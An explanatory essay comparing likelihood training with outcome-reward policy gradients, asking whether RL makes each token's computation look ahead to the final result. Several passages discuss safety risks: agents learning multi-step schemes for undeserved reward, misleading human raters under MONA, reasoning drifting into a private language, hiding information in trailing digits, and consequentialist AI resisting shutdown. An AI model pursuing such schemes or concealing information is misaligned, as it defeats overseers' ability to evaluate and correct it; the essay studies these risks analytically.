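# Does end-of-episode reward make each step of a model's computation look ahead to the outcome?

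## How likelihood training and policy gradients update a single step

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train such models in two main ways. In likelihood training, the model is given existing text, and the training procedure raises the probability it assigns to each next token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text, a grader scores it, and the procedure raises the probability of tokens that led to a good score and lowers the probability of those that led to a bad one. Often the score comes only at the end, based on whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or a program passes its tests, but the procedure uses it to adjust the probability of every token in the text. The question is whether this makes the model look ahead to the finished answer as it computes each token, in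 a way that a model trained only on existing text does not.

### How a transformer writes

Nearly all of these models are transformers. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines this design formally, with a simplified rule for attention. A transformer turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, adds a code for the token's position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. In each layer, every position first uses attention to gather information from itself and earlier positions only. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares a position's query with the keys at the positions available to it, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds. A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position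 separately.

To choose the next token, the model multiplies the top hidden state at the last position by an unembedding matrix (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs again.

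An early position can affect a later one in two ways. The token written there joins the context, so everything afterwards depends on it. Later positions can also attend to the hidden states computed there, which can hold a lot of information that the token does not show. Much of the disagreement about looking ahead concerns which of these two routes a training method acts on.

### Scoring a fixed text

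Likelihood training minimises the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text, and π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the true token at position t after reading the true tokens before it. A token that the model expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one it expected with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Multiplying the conditional probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, so the loss is simply the negative logarithm of that. As Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, point out, the same loss serves for pretraining on general text, for midtraining on curated text and for supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The data differ, and in fine-tuning the prompt tokens carry no weight.

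In likelihood training, a model predicts the token at position t after reading the true tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. A model in use reads its own earlier output instead, including its mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that people often conflate the two situations. They calculate that a model that errs on one token in a hundred when given the true prefix will, when writing by itself, make at least one error within 200 tokens about 86 per cent of the time. Teacher forcing hides this accumulation because every prediction starts from a correct prefix. A bad guess at position 3 raises the loss at position 3 but does not change the input to position 4.

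### Scoring the model's own text

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the vocabulary of reinforcement learning onto text generation. The policy is the model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next step. The state, sₜ, is the prompt plus everything written so far. The step, aₜ, is the next token, though for a model that operates a browser or a robot it may be an action in that environment. An episode is the run of steps over which training adds up rewards, here one full response. The trajectory is the sequence of states and steps that the episode produced.

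An outcome reward is a single number given for the final result, with no reward for the steps before it. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from t to the end of the episode. Some methods shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Language model training nearly always sets γ to 1, so with an outcome reward, every step of a response has the same return.

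The policy-gradient estimator, in the general form that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave it, is the average over many episodes of

Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The part after Ψₜ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) most increases the log-probability of the step the model took. Ψₜ is a number, the credit for that step, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as "how good was it?" The update therefore makes each step the model took more likely, in proportion to how well things turned out, or less likely if they turned out badly. The method doesn't differentiate the reward, so a test suite or an answer checker can supply it.

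Schulman and colleagues list several quantities that can serve as Ψₜ, including the total reward of the episode, the reward that followed the step, and that later reward minus a baseline. The baseline is a reference value, such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt, so an answer gets positive credit only if it scores higher than the baseline. Some methods also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good each state is.

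### The third token of one answer

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a word problem that can help compare the two updates. Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 to a friend. How many does she have now? Suppose the training text answers "3 + 2 − 1 = 4" and each symbol is a token, so the third token is "2". Suppose also that after "3 +" the model gives "2" a probability of 0.6, "1" a probability of 0.3, and all other tokens a combined probability of 0.1.

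The gradient of a log-probability has a simple form at the level of logits. The token in question goes up by one minus its probability, and every other token goes down by its own probability. Multiplying by the credit gives the push on the third position, before any scaling for step size:

| Training on | Credit | Push on "2" | Push on "1" | Push on all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The given text "3 + 2 − 1 = 4" (likelihood) | 1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
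| The model's own "3 + 2 − 1 = 4", reward +1 (policy gradient) | +1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| The model's own "3 + 2 + 1 = 6", reward −1 (policy gradient) | −1 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

On a correct answer that matches the text, the two methods make the same update. They differ in the last row. The model made its mistake at the fourth token, writing "+" for "−", but the checker only marked the answer wrong, and in the setup that Zhu and colleagues study, all the tokens of a response share its reward. The policy gradient therefore pushes "2" down, although "2" was a good token to write. (Their formulas give the same directions, with an extra factor for the probability of the sampled token.) With rewards of 1 and 0, the wrong answer would produce no push, but subtracting a baseline of 0.5 would change the two credits to +0.5 and −0.5.

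The update from a single answer can move a token's probability in the wrong direction, and it takes many answers to correct the error. Averaged over a large sample, the probability of "2" at the third position rises if answers with "2" there are correct more often than answers with another token there.

Likelihood training makes no such comparison. It raises the probability of "2" because the text has "2" in that position, regardless of what follows. It also doesn't matter whether the model would have opened with "3 −" on its own, because teacher forcing supplies the "+" before the third prediction.

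*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the likelihood gradient as a policy gradient on an episode one token long, which shows that the contrast does not come from whether the formula contains a reward. The model samples a token; if it matches the text, the reward is one divided by the probability the model gave it, and otherwise the reward is zero. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, the probability of sampling the true token cancels the division, leaving exactly ∇ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). The implied reward depends only on information available at step t. Under an outcome reward, the credit for "2" depends on later tokens, which did not exist when the model chose "2" and which that choice influenced.

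### Three ways to be short-sighted

People often call next-token training myopic, or short-sighted. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), janus, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, distinguished three meanings of the word.

A model is cognitively myopic if it does not think about the future at all. Likelihood training gives little reason to expect cognitive myopia. The best way to predict the next move in a recorded chess game may be to work out, several moves deep, how the opponent would reply to each candidate move. The loss on that one move is then enough to favour a model that looks ahead.

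A model has prediction myopia if the hidden states at each position serve only the prediction at that position. According to janus, transformers do not fit this description well either, because of attention. When the model predicts the final "4" badly, the gradient flows back through attention and changes what the network computes at earlier positions, including the third. Training can therefore give up some accuracy on the current token to improve accuracy on later ones. In the comments, Caspar Oesterheld attributes this tradeoff to limited capacity, where the same intermediate computations have to serve both predictions.

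The remaining sense is consequence-blindness, where a model makes its choices without regard to their effects. Likelihood training on human text is consequence-blind almost by definition, because the text already exists and no prediction can change it. The rest of a story might be easier to predict if the hero died on page two, but predicting the death does not change the story, so it does not make the later text any easier to predict.

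Oesterheld also offered a toy model that is consequence-blind but not prediction-myopic. A shared component f turns an input x into an internal summary. One component, g₁, predicts a quantity z₁ from the summary, and another, g₂, predicts a second quantity z₂ from the summary and the true z₁, as in teacher forcing. Training adjusts f to improve both predictions, so if f is small it will lose some accuracy on z₁ to do better on z₂. The processing in f is therefore not prediction-myopic. Now suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, and depends on x in some complicated way when z₁ is 1. Predicting z₂ would be easier if z₁ were 0 more often, but training doesn't bias g₁ towards 0, because the output of g₁ changes neither the data nor what g₂ receives. Training would favor that bias only if the output of g₁ determined z₁, with z₂ following from it, and g₁ received credit for the success of g₂.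 An outcome reward on a model's own text meets both conditions.

The distinction matters for safety because a model that ignores the effects of its actions has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown as a means to something else. It can still imitate people who do such things, as janus notes. This blindness to effects is also incomplete once the training text includes language model output, since the data may then depend on what the model does. A model trained on a myopic goal may still not be myopic itself.

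When a model is trained with policy gradients on its own output, the training is no longer consequence-blind. Each sampled token enters the context, later tokens depend on it, and the reward they earn multiplies that token's update. Likelihood training had already weakened the other two kinds of short-sightedness without any reward. It is much less clear whether policy gradients weaken them further by making the hidden states at every step serve the final outcome, and by making the model forecast that outcome.

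Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that training selects a step for its effect on the outcome, so that tokens which tended to lead to success become more probable. The second is that the network computes something at that step that is useful later. The third is that the network represents the outcome and uses that representation to choose a token, writing "2" because it predicts that "2" will lead to a correct answer. The first claim could be true of a model that writes "2" only because "2" led to success in similar places before, with no prediction of the answer in its hidden states.

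## The case that end-of-episode reward ties every step to the outcome

The argument for a real difference between the two methods is that rewarding a model for the outcome of its own text ends the consequence-blindness of likelihood training. After OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before answering, a commenter under janus's post wrote that next-token prediction in o1 was "definitely not consequence blind". According to the commenter, this kind of training makes a model more consequentialist, meaning that it chooses what to write for the sake of the results.

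A very small example can test most of this. A model writes one token, either A (probability 0.8) or B (probability 0.2). The environment then produces success with probability 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B, and failure otherwise.

### Why later rewards count and earlier ones drop out

Let rₖ be the reward at step k, and let J be the expected sum of all the rewards in an episode. Policy-gradient training tries to increase J. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, begins from the fact that the reward at step k depends only on what has happened up to step k. Its expected value is therefore an average over the possible openings of the episode, where an opening runs from the first state to the k-th step. The identity ∇p = p ∇ log p turns the gradient of that average into something that sampling can estimate:

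∇E[rₖ] = E[ rₖ ∇ log p(opening up to step k) ]

The probability of an opening is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each step, and the environment's probability for each new state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain the model's parameters. This leaves

∇E[rₖ] = E[ rₖ (∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)) ]

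Each reward multiplies the terms for its own step and every earlier step, and no others. Adding up all the rewards and collecting the terms that belong to step t gives

∇J = Σₜ E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + …) ]

The term in brackets is the undiscounted sum of rewards from step t to the end of the episode.

Introductory courses usually go the other way. They multiply every step by the total reward of the episode, and then strike out the past rewards on the ground that an action cannot influence the past. This also needs a proof, since a past reward does change the size of the update in any single episode. The proof is that the policy's probabilities in a given state add up to one whatever the parameters are, so

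Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose the model in the example had received a bonus of 1 before it wrote anything. Whenever it writes A, the bonus pushes the logit of A up by 0.2, which is one minus A's probability. Whenever it writes B, the bonus pushes the logit of A down by 0.8. Since the model writes A four times as often, the average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same identity lets one add or remove any term that does not depend on the sampled action. Dropping past rewards, such as this bonus, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

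The same reasoning does not cancel the later rewards. The cancellation works only if the odds of each choice stay as the policy set them, and a later event can carry information about the choice that changes those odds. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to the company's Spinning Up tutorials, gives the example of someone who chooses each morning between a jog and going to work early, with even odds. Nothing that happened before the choice changes those odds, but anyone who learns afterwards that the person went to work early knows that there was no jog.

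In the A/B example, 8 per cent of all episodes are successes after A (0.8 × 0.1) and 12 per cent are successes after B (0.2 × 0.6). The average return is 0.20. Among the successful episodes B accounts for 60 per cent, although the model writes it only 20 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average push on the logit of A comes out as follows:

| Episode | Share of episodes | Reward | Push on A's logit | Contribution to the average |
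|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then success | 0.08 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.016 |
| A, then failure | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then success | 0.12 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.096 |
| B, then failure | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | −0.08 |

The logit of B gets the opposite push, +0.08. Training moves the model away from its favourite token and towards the one that works.

A shorter calculation gives the same numbers. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking step a in state s, and V(s) is the policy's average return from s. The expected push on the logit of a is π(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − V(s)). For A this is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.08, and for B it is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = +0.08. Siboni points out that the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, already writes the gradient in terms of Q, so past rewards do not appear in it.

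The formula ties each token to the outcome more closely than the phrase "credit for later reward" suggests. On average, an outcome reward moves a token's logit only to the extent that the token changes the expected outcome. If tokens A and B led to success equally often, the average push on both would be zero, however large the reward. This holds for the first token of a response as much as for the last, because the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there are no earlier rewards to exclude.

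Q also depends on what the model does later. Suppose A led to poor results because the model handled the later steps badly, and further training raised the success rate after A from 0.1 to 0.9. The average return would then be 0.84, and the push on A would become positive, at 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.84) = +0.048. Training therefore fits early steps to the model's later behaviour and keeps adjusting them as that behaviour changes.

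### The same choice in a fixed text

Now suppose someone records many such episodes as text, each consisting of A or B followed by "success" or "failure", with the same frequencies. A model trained on these records to maximize likelihood learns to write A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, like the source.

Under teacher forcing, a model can't make its later predictions easier by changing its prediction for the first token, because it reads whichever token the record contains. The word after A is "failure" nine times in ten, so a good model's average loss on that word is only about 0.33 (using natural logarithms). After B the outcome is much less certain, and the average loss is about 0.67. A model that could steer the text would therefore lower its later loss by writing A every time. But the records contain A 80 per cent of the time, so the average loss on the outcome word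 stays at 0.39 whatever the model predicts for the first token. If the model raised its probability for A to 0.95, its average loss on the first token would rise from 0.50 to 0.64, and its loss on the outcome word would not change.

The general reason is that the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If the data contain token x with probability p(x) and the model predicts q(x), then the expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by

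Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and the best prediction for the text is the true distribution over texts, whose next-token probabilities are the true ones. So a predictor optimized only for the next token and one optimized for the entire document should assign the same probabilities if both have enough capacity.

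To predict the second word well under likelihood training, the model has to learn that success follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.6. It can learn this and still write A four times in five, because likelihood training doesn't push it to use these probabilities when choosing the first token. Policy-gradient training does change that choice, but it doesn't require the model to be able to state the two probabilities.

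Whether training is sensitive to the effects of a model's outputs depends on how the training is set up. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic AI that makes predictions, warns of performative prediction, where a forecast changes the probability of the event it forecasts. A published prediction of a bank run, for example, may help to cause one. If developers then train the forecaster on what happened, its earlier outputs have influenced its later training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formally requires that training contain no such loop, a condition called consequence-invariant training. This rules out reinforcement learning that selects a predictor for its effects on the world. It also rules out saving several versions of a predictor during training and keeping the one with the lowest error after deployment.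 That practice involves no policy gradient, but it still selects for effects, because a version whose forecasts made events easier to predict would have an advantage.

### Two routes from a later result to an early step

So far the argument covers only how an earlier step affects later ones through the token the model writes. Later positions also use the hidden states at earlier positions, so anyone who argues that reinforcement learning makes a difference needs to specify which of these two routes is new under it.

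A theorem in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) makes the separation exact. For any calculation that mixes differentiable functions with random draws, it splits the gradient of the expected cost into two parts. The first part multiplies the gradient of each sampled variable's log-probability by the sum of the costs that the variable influences. The second part covers costs that the parameters reach through an unbroken chain of differentiable functions. Ordinary backpropagation computes this second part, working backwards from the loss to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it.

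Likelihood training on a given text has no random draws between the parameters and the loss, so only the second part of the theorem applies. That part includes the gradient through attention, which adjusts the hidden states at the third position to improve the prediction of the ninth token. It has no term for choosing the third token, because that token came from the text.

With an outcome reward, the parameters affect the reward only through the sampled tokens. A small change in a logit changes the probability of writing "2" but does not turn "2" into something slightly different, so backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling step. The first part of the theorem therefore applies, and the later reward multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability, which can be calculated without knowing how the environment works.

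The log-probability of the ninth token also still depends on the hidden states at the third position. When an update makes a successful ninth token more likely, it also changes the earlier computation that the ninth prediction used.

| | Through the token written at the early step | Through hidden states that later positions read |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training on existing text | Closed, because the text supplies the token | Open: early computation changes to help predict later tokens of the text |
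| Policy gradient with an outcome reward | Open: the later reward scales the update to the token | Open: early computation changes to favour later tokens that preceded success |

Reinforcement learning therefore adds the token route and changes the purpose of the hidden-state route. How much the hidden-state route already does in ordinary pretraining has to be measured.

Oesterheld's comment under janus's post gives an example in which one component of a model can help another only through the tokens it outputs. The first component must output a Fibonacci number and the second must output the next one, but only the first is large enough to calculate Fibonacci numbers. Given the tenth number, 55, the second component could find the eleventh if it also knew the ninth, 34, since 55 + 34 = 89. The first component could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which is very nearly right and includes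 the missing number in its last digits.

Likelihood training does not produce this trick. The second component receives the true 55 from the data, so the extra digits never reach it. The digits also make the first answer slightly wrong, and the update to the first component does not depend on how well the second one does. With an outcome reward on the model's own output, the trick could increase the reward.

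*o1 is a bad idea*, a 2024 LessWrong post, raises much the same concern about written reasoning. The post argues that when an ordinary language model is asked to reason step by step, the words it writes are at least roughly how it gets to the answer, because it learned from people who used words that way, and imitating human text keeps it close to the way people write. According to the post, o1's training instead rewards any pattern in the reasoning that leads to better answers. That pattern may be sounder reasoning, a turn of phrase that happens to prompt the model into doing better later on, or in principle a private language, though the post does not claim to have found one in o1.

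### What a step has to compute

An advocate of the case can further argue that an outcome reward changes which information the network uses when it chooses a token. The A/B example can show this if half of the prompts contain the word "red" and the other half the word "blue". After "red", A still succeeds with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.6. After "blue", these probabilities are swapped. At first the model ignores the colour and writes A with probability 0.8 in both cases.

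After "red", the expected push on the logit of A is −0.08, as before. After "blue", the average return is 0.50 and the push is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.08. If a network treats the two prompts alike, these pushes cancel, and it can succeed at most 35 per cent of the time, whatever its fixed preference between A and B. A network whose choice depends on the colour can reach 60 per cent. The pushes on the parameters that connect the colour to the choice do not cancel, so training builds that connection, and the computation at the first step comes to depend on the colour, which matters only because of what happens later.

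Suppose instead that the model learns from text whose writers ignored the colour and wrote A 80 per cent of the time. The colour then doesn't help predict the first token, so likelihood training gives the model no reason to use it there. The model still needs the colour to predict the outcome word. It might process the colour early and store the result in a hidden state, or look back at the prompt when it reaches that word, but neither changes the choice between A and B.

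The general form of this argument is probably the best one. An ideal predictor's output depends on what the writer of the text would put next, whereas an ideal policy's output depends on which available step leads to the best outcome. Whatever in the context helps identify that step is therefore worth computing when choosing. When the consequences are hard to work out, as with a move in an unfamiliar game or the first line of a long proof, a network that can forecast them has an advantage over one that cannot. In the colour example, though, the network could learn to write B after "red" and A after "blue" without forecasting success.

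*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) starts from the same contrast to make a much larger claim about artificial superintelligence. It argues that an AI that achieves impressive things must have some way of finding the actions that achieve them, and that only two ways work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that bring about a desired future, as reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms do. The other is imitation of skilled humans. The post treats consequentialism as dangerous by default, but it attributes the capabilities of the language models of early 2026 almost entirely to imitation during pretraining. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, which should make that attribution less certain. A reader can therefore accept everything in the A/B example and still doubt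 that outcome rewards account for much of what a particular language model does.

### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) puts the argument in a form that does not depend on any particular training formula. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. One node stands for the decision, one or more utility nodes stand for what the agent is to maximise, and the rest stand for facts about the world.

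An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting utility. To test for this, one takes an optimal decision and asks what would happen if X alone behaved as though the agent had decided differently, while everything else followed from the actual decision. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U with X as it would be under decision d | observations ] ≠ E[ U | observations ]

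for some alternative decision d. In the A/B example with an outcome reward, the optimal decision is B and the expected utility is 0.6. If the environment responded as though the model had written A, the expected utility would be 0.1. The two differ, so the model has a control incentive on the environment's response. In likelihood training the decision is the prediction, and the later text is the same whatever the prediction was. The two sides are equal, and there is no incentive.

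Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Their main example is a system that recommends posts and aims for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change the opinions. If its designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, the path through the opinions disappears.

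They distinguish a control incentive from the value of control, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not the agent can. In likelihood training, a predictor would get a lower loss if the rest of the text were easier to predict, so the text has value of control. But no arrow runs from the prediction to the text, so there is no control incentive.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the criterion to whole episodes in *MONA*. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method from Google DeepMind. It rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, but not for what actually happens later. This is meant to stop an agent from learning schemes in which an early action sets up a later one to collect undeserved reward.

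Their Theorem 3.1 compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the diagram for the ordinary kind, the action aᵢ leads to the state sᵢ, each state leads to the next, and each state yields a reward that counts as utility. For any later step j there is then a path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

By the criterion, an agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. Under MONA, later rewards no longer count as utility for aᵢ, so the agent has control incentives only on the state sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval. It still has an incentive to manipulate the approval, for example by misleading a human rater about how well the action will turn out.

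The theorem is the most general statement of the case, but it has three limits. First, a diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of probabilities consistent with its arrows produces one. If A and B had the same chance of success, the arrows would be unchanged but there would be no incentive. Second, the criterion does not measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In a thousand-token response, a path leads from every comma to the reward, though most of the commas may make no noticeable difference. Third, the definition concerns optimal policies, while a trained network is only the product of limited, noisy training.

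Whether training ties a step to later outcomes also depends on what counts as a step. In Farquhar and colleagues' usage, a step ends when the environment returns a reward or a response that the policy could take into account. In their experiments with language models, ordinary reinforcement learning found two-step schemes that MONA avoided, and each step was a complete answer of up to 4,096 tokens. MONA does not train an answer on the rewards for later answers, but it still trains the answer's first token on the reward for that whole answer. Even this deliberately short-sighted method therefore trains individual tokens on their consequences.

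Farquhar and colleagues also accept that a behaviour may still occur after the incentive for it is removed. An agent trained to look a fixed number of steps ahead may make the opening move of a longer scheme by accident, because the move also happens to be useful within that horizon. The agent then only has to work out the rest of the scheme. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such schemes, but they cannot rule it out. Other training may also have given a model a character that leads it to pursue schemes its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They note that agents trained myopically can still have policies that work over long stretches of time, without anyone intending it. Their example is a language model that learns only to predict the next token but still writes coherent paragraphs.

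## The case that next-token training already looks ahead

As acknowledged above, likelihood training can make early computation useful for later predictions, and a model can learn from records what tends to follow each choice. A critic can argue that training on existing text alone therefore already encourages a model to look ahead, and that an outcome reward adds much less foresight than the A/B example suggests. The critic can cite measurements of what gradients through attention do, a theorem about next-token prediction, and plans that researchers have found inside trained models.

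### Training with the gradients between positions removed

Likelihood training leaves open the route through hidden states, in which an error at a later position changes what the network computes at an earlier one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this route matters. Suppose each position i had its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient of the total loss is then a sum of terms

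∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ for every i ≤ j

The term changes the computation at position i to improve the prediction at position j. These are the same position when i equals j, but when i is smaller than j, the term changes the computation at an earlier position to help a later prediction.

Wu and colleagues contrast two explanations for why early hidden states are useful later. Under pre-caching, the network computes features at an early position that don't help the current prediction, because they will help later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to help later ones, so the network computes them without any pressure to help later predictions. Only pre-caching depends on the terms where i is smaller than j.

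They therefore trained models without those terms, a method they call myopic training. Later positions still attend to earlier hidden states and use the information in them. But training treats those states as fixed, so it never adjusts the computation at the third token to reduce an error at the ninth.

The first test used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin flip. The target is x if the coin shows 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it shows 1. A two-layer transformer can do well by calculating sin(10x) at each position in the first layer, even though that value doesn't help with the current target, and adding up the ten stored values in the second layer when the coin shows 1. The alternative is to calculate ten sines at once in a single layer, which is much harder.

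The ordinary models stored the sines even when the coin showed 1 only once in a hundred flips, so that a stored value had about a 90 per cent chance of never being used. At that rate, the ordinary model's loss divided by the probability of a 1 was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and about 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

On English text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained networks of the GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

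| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No use of earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94 per cent of the benefit of context remains when no position prepares anything for another. In a further run, a new network read the hidden states of the finished ordinary model and was trained only to improve its own next-token predictions. Its loss was 3.26, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The trade janus described, in which a transformer gives up some accuracy on the current token to help predict later ones, does occur in principle, but it was very small in this model.

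Wu and colleagues tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the myopic model's disadvantage grew with size. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at the top of that range. However, these runs started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the gap reflects both what myopic training can learn and how well a network adapts when switched from ordinary to myopic training.

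*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a far larger gap in tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Breadcrumbs are therefore not always enough for small models. Part of the reason is that some useful mechanisms need two layers of attention in sequence. For example, each position first stores which token came before it, and a later position then looks up that information. If the information never helps prediction at the position that stores it, myopic training does not teach the model to store it. Myopic training still left simple syntax almost intact.

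Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way for useful information to get into an early hidden state, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at some positions also runs at others, where its result may be useful only later. This involves no gradient from the later position to the earlier one.

The last experiment by Rofin and colleagues separates storing information for later use from forecasting the next few words, both of which are often called look-ahead. They studied individual features in Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained Google model. Features are directions in the hidden state that each stand for some recognisable property. For each one, they estimated how much removing it disturbed later predictions compared with the next one, and how much it helped a simple linear readout name tokens up to five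 places ahead. The features that mattered most to later positions contributed less to this readout, which Rofin and colleagues take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. A network can store the structure of a program for later use without forecasting the next few words, and it can forecast those words from features that it computes for the next token anyway.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a tension inside the transformer between using hidden states for the current prediction and using them for later ones. That tension exists without any reward. So the second of the three claims, that the network computes things at one step that are useful later, already holds for likelihood training, to a degree that depends on the model and the text. These experiments all used fixed text, so they cannot show how much an outcome reward would add.

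### What an ideal next-token score contains

The theorem, from *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025), starts from the chain rule of probability. For any distribution over complete responses, including one that favours responses for how they end, adding up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with a given token gives the probability of that first token. The probability of the second token given the first can be found the same way, and so on. Every distribution over complete responses therefore has exactly one next-token rule that produces it.

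Reinforcement learning on language models usually aims at a distribution of this kind. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the new model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. If the penalty has a weight of one, the best possible policy is

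p\*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is a complete response, R is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward.

To generate from this distribution token by token, the model needs a score q for each possible next token a in state s, which the softmax then turns into a probability:

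q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a)

V(s) = log Σ_b exp q(s, b)

Here r is the logarithm of the token's reference probability, plus the reward if the token ends the response. V sums over everything that could come next and is zero once the response is over. Because V at one step depends on q at the following step, the calculation has to run backwards from the end.

Suppose each response has two tokens. The first is A or B, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The second is C or D, and D has probability 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example, but now the model writes the second token itself. A checker gives a reward R of log 10, about 2.3, if the response ends in D and 0 if it ends in C, so exp(R) is 10 for D and 1 for C.

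The calculation begins with the second token. After A, the exponentiated scores are 0.9 for C and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for D, which add up to 1.9. After B, they are 0.4 for C and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for D, which add up to 6.4. The logarithms of these totals are the values of V, about 0.64 after A and 1.86 after B. One step back, each first token's reference probability is multiplied by its total:

| First token | Reference probability | exp(V) | Product | Probability under the best policy |
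|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.2 | 6.4 | 1.28 | 0.46 |

Weighting the four complete responses directly gives the same answer. So the score for the first token contains a term for every way the response could continue, even though the model outputs only one token at a time.

Blondel and colleagues prove that the conversion between whole-response scores and next-token scores is one-to-one. They also prove that teacher forcing and training on whole sequences reach the same minimum loss when there is no limit on what functions the learner can represent. An ideal learner trained by likelihood on a large body of text sampled from the best policy above would write B first with probability 0.46, without ever receiving a reward. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not, in principle, prevent a model from taking the future into account.

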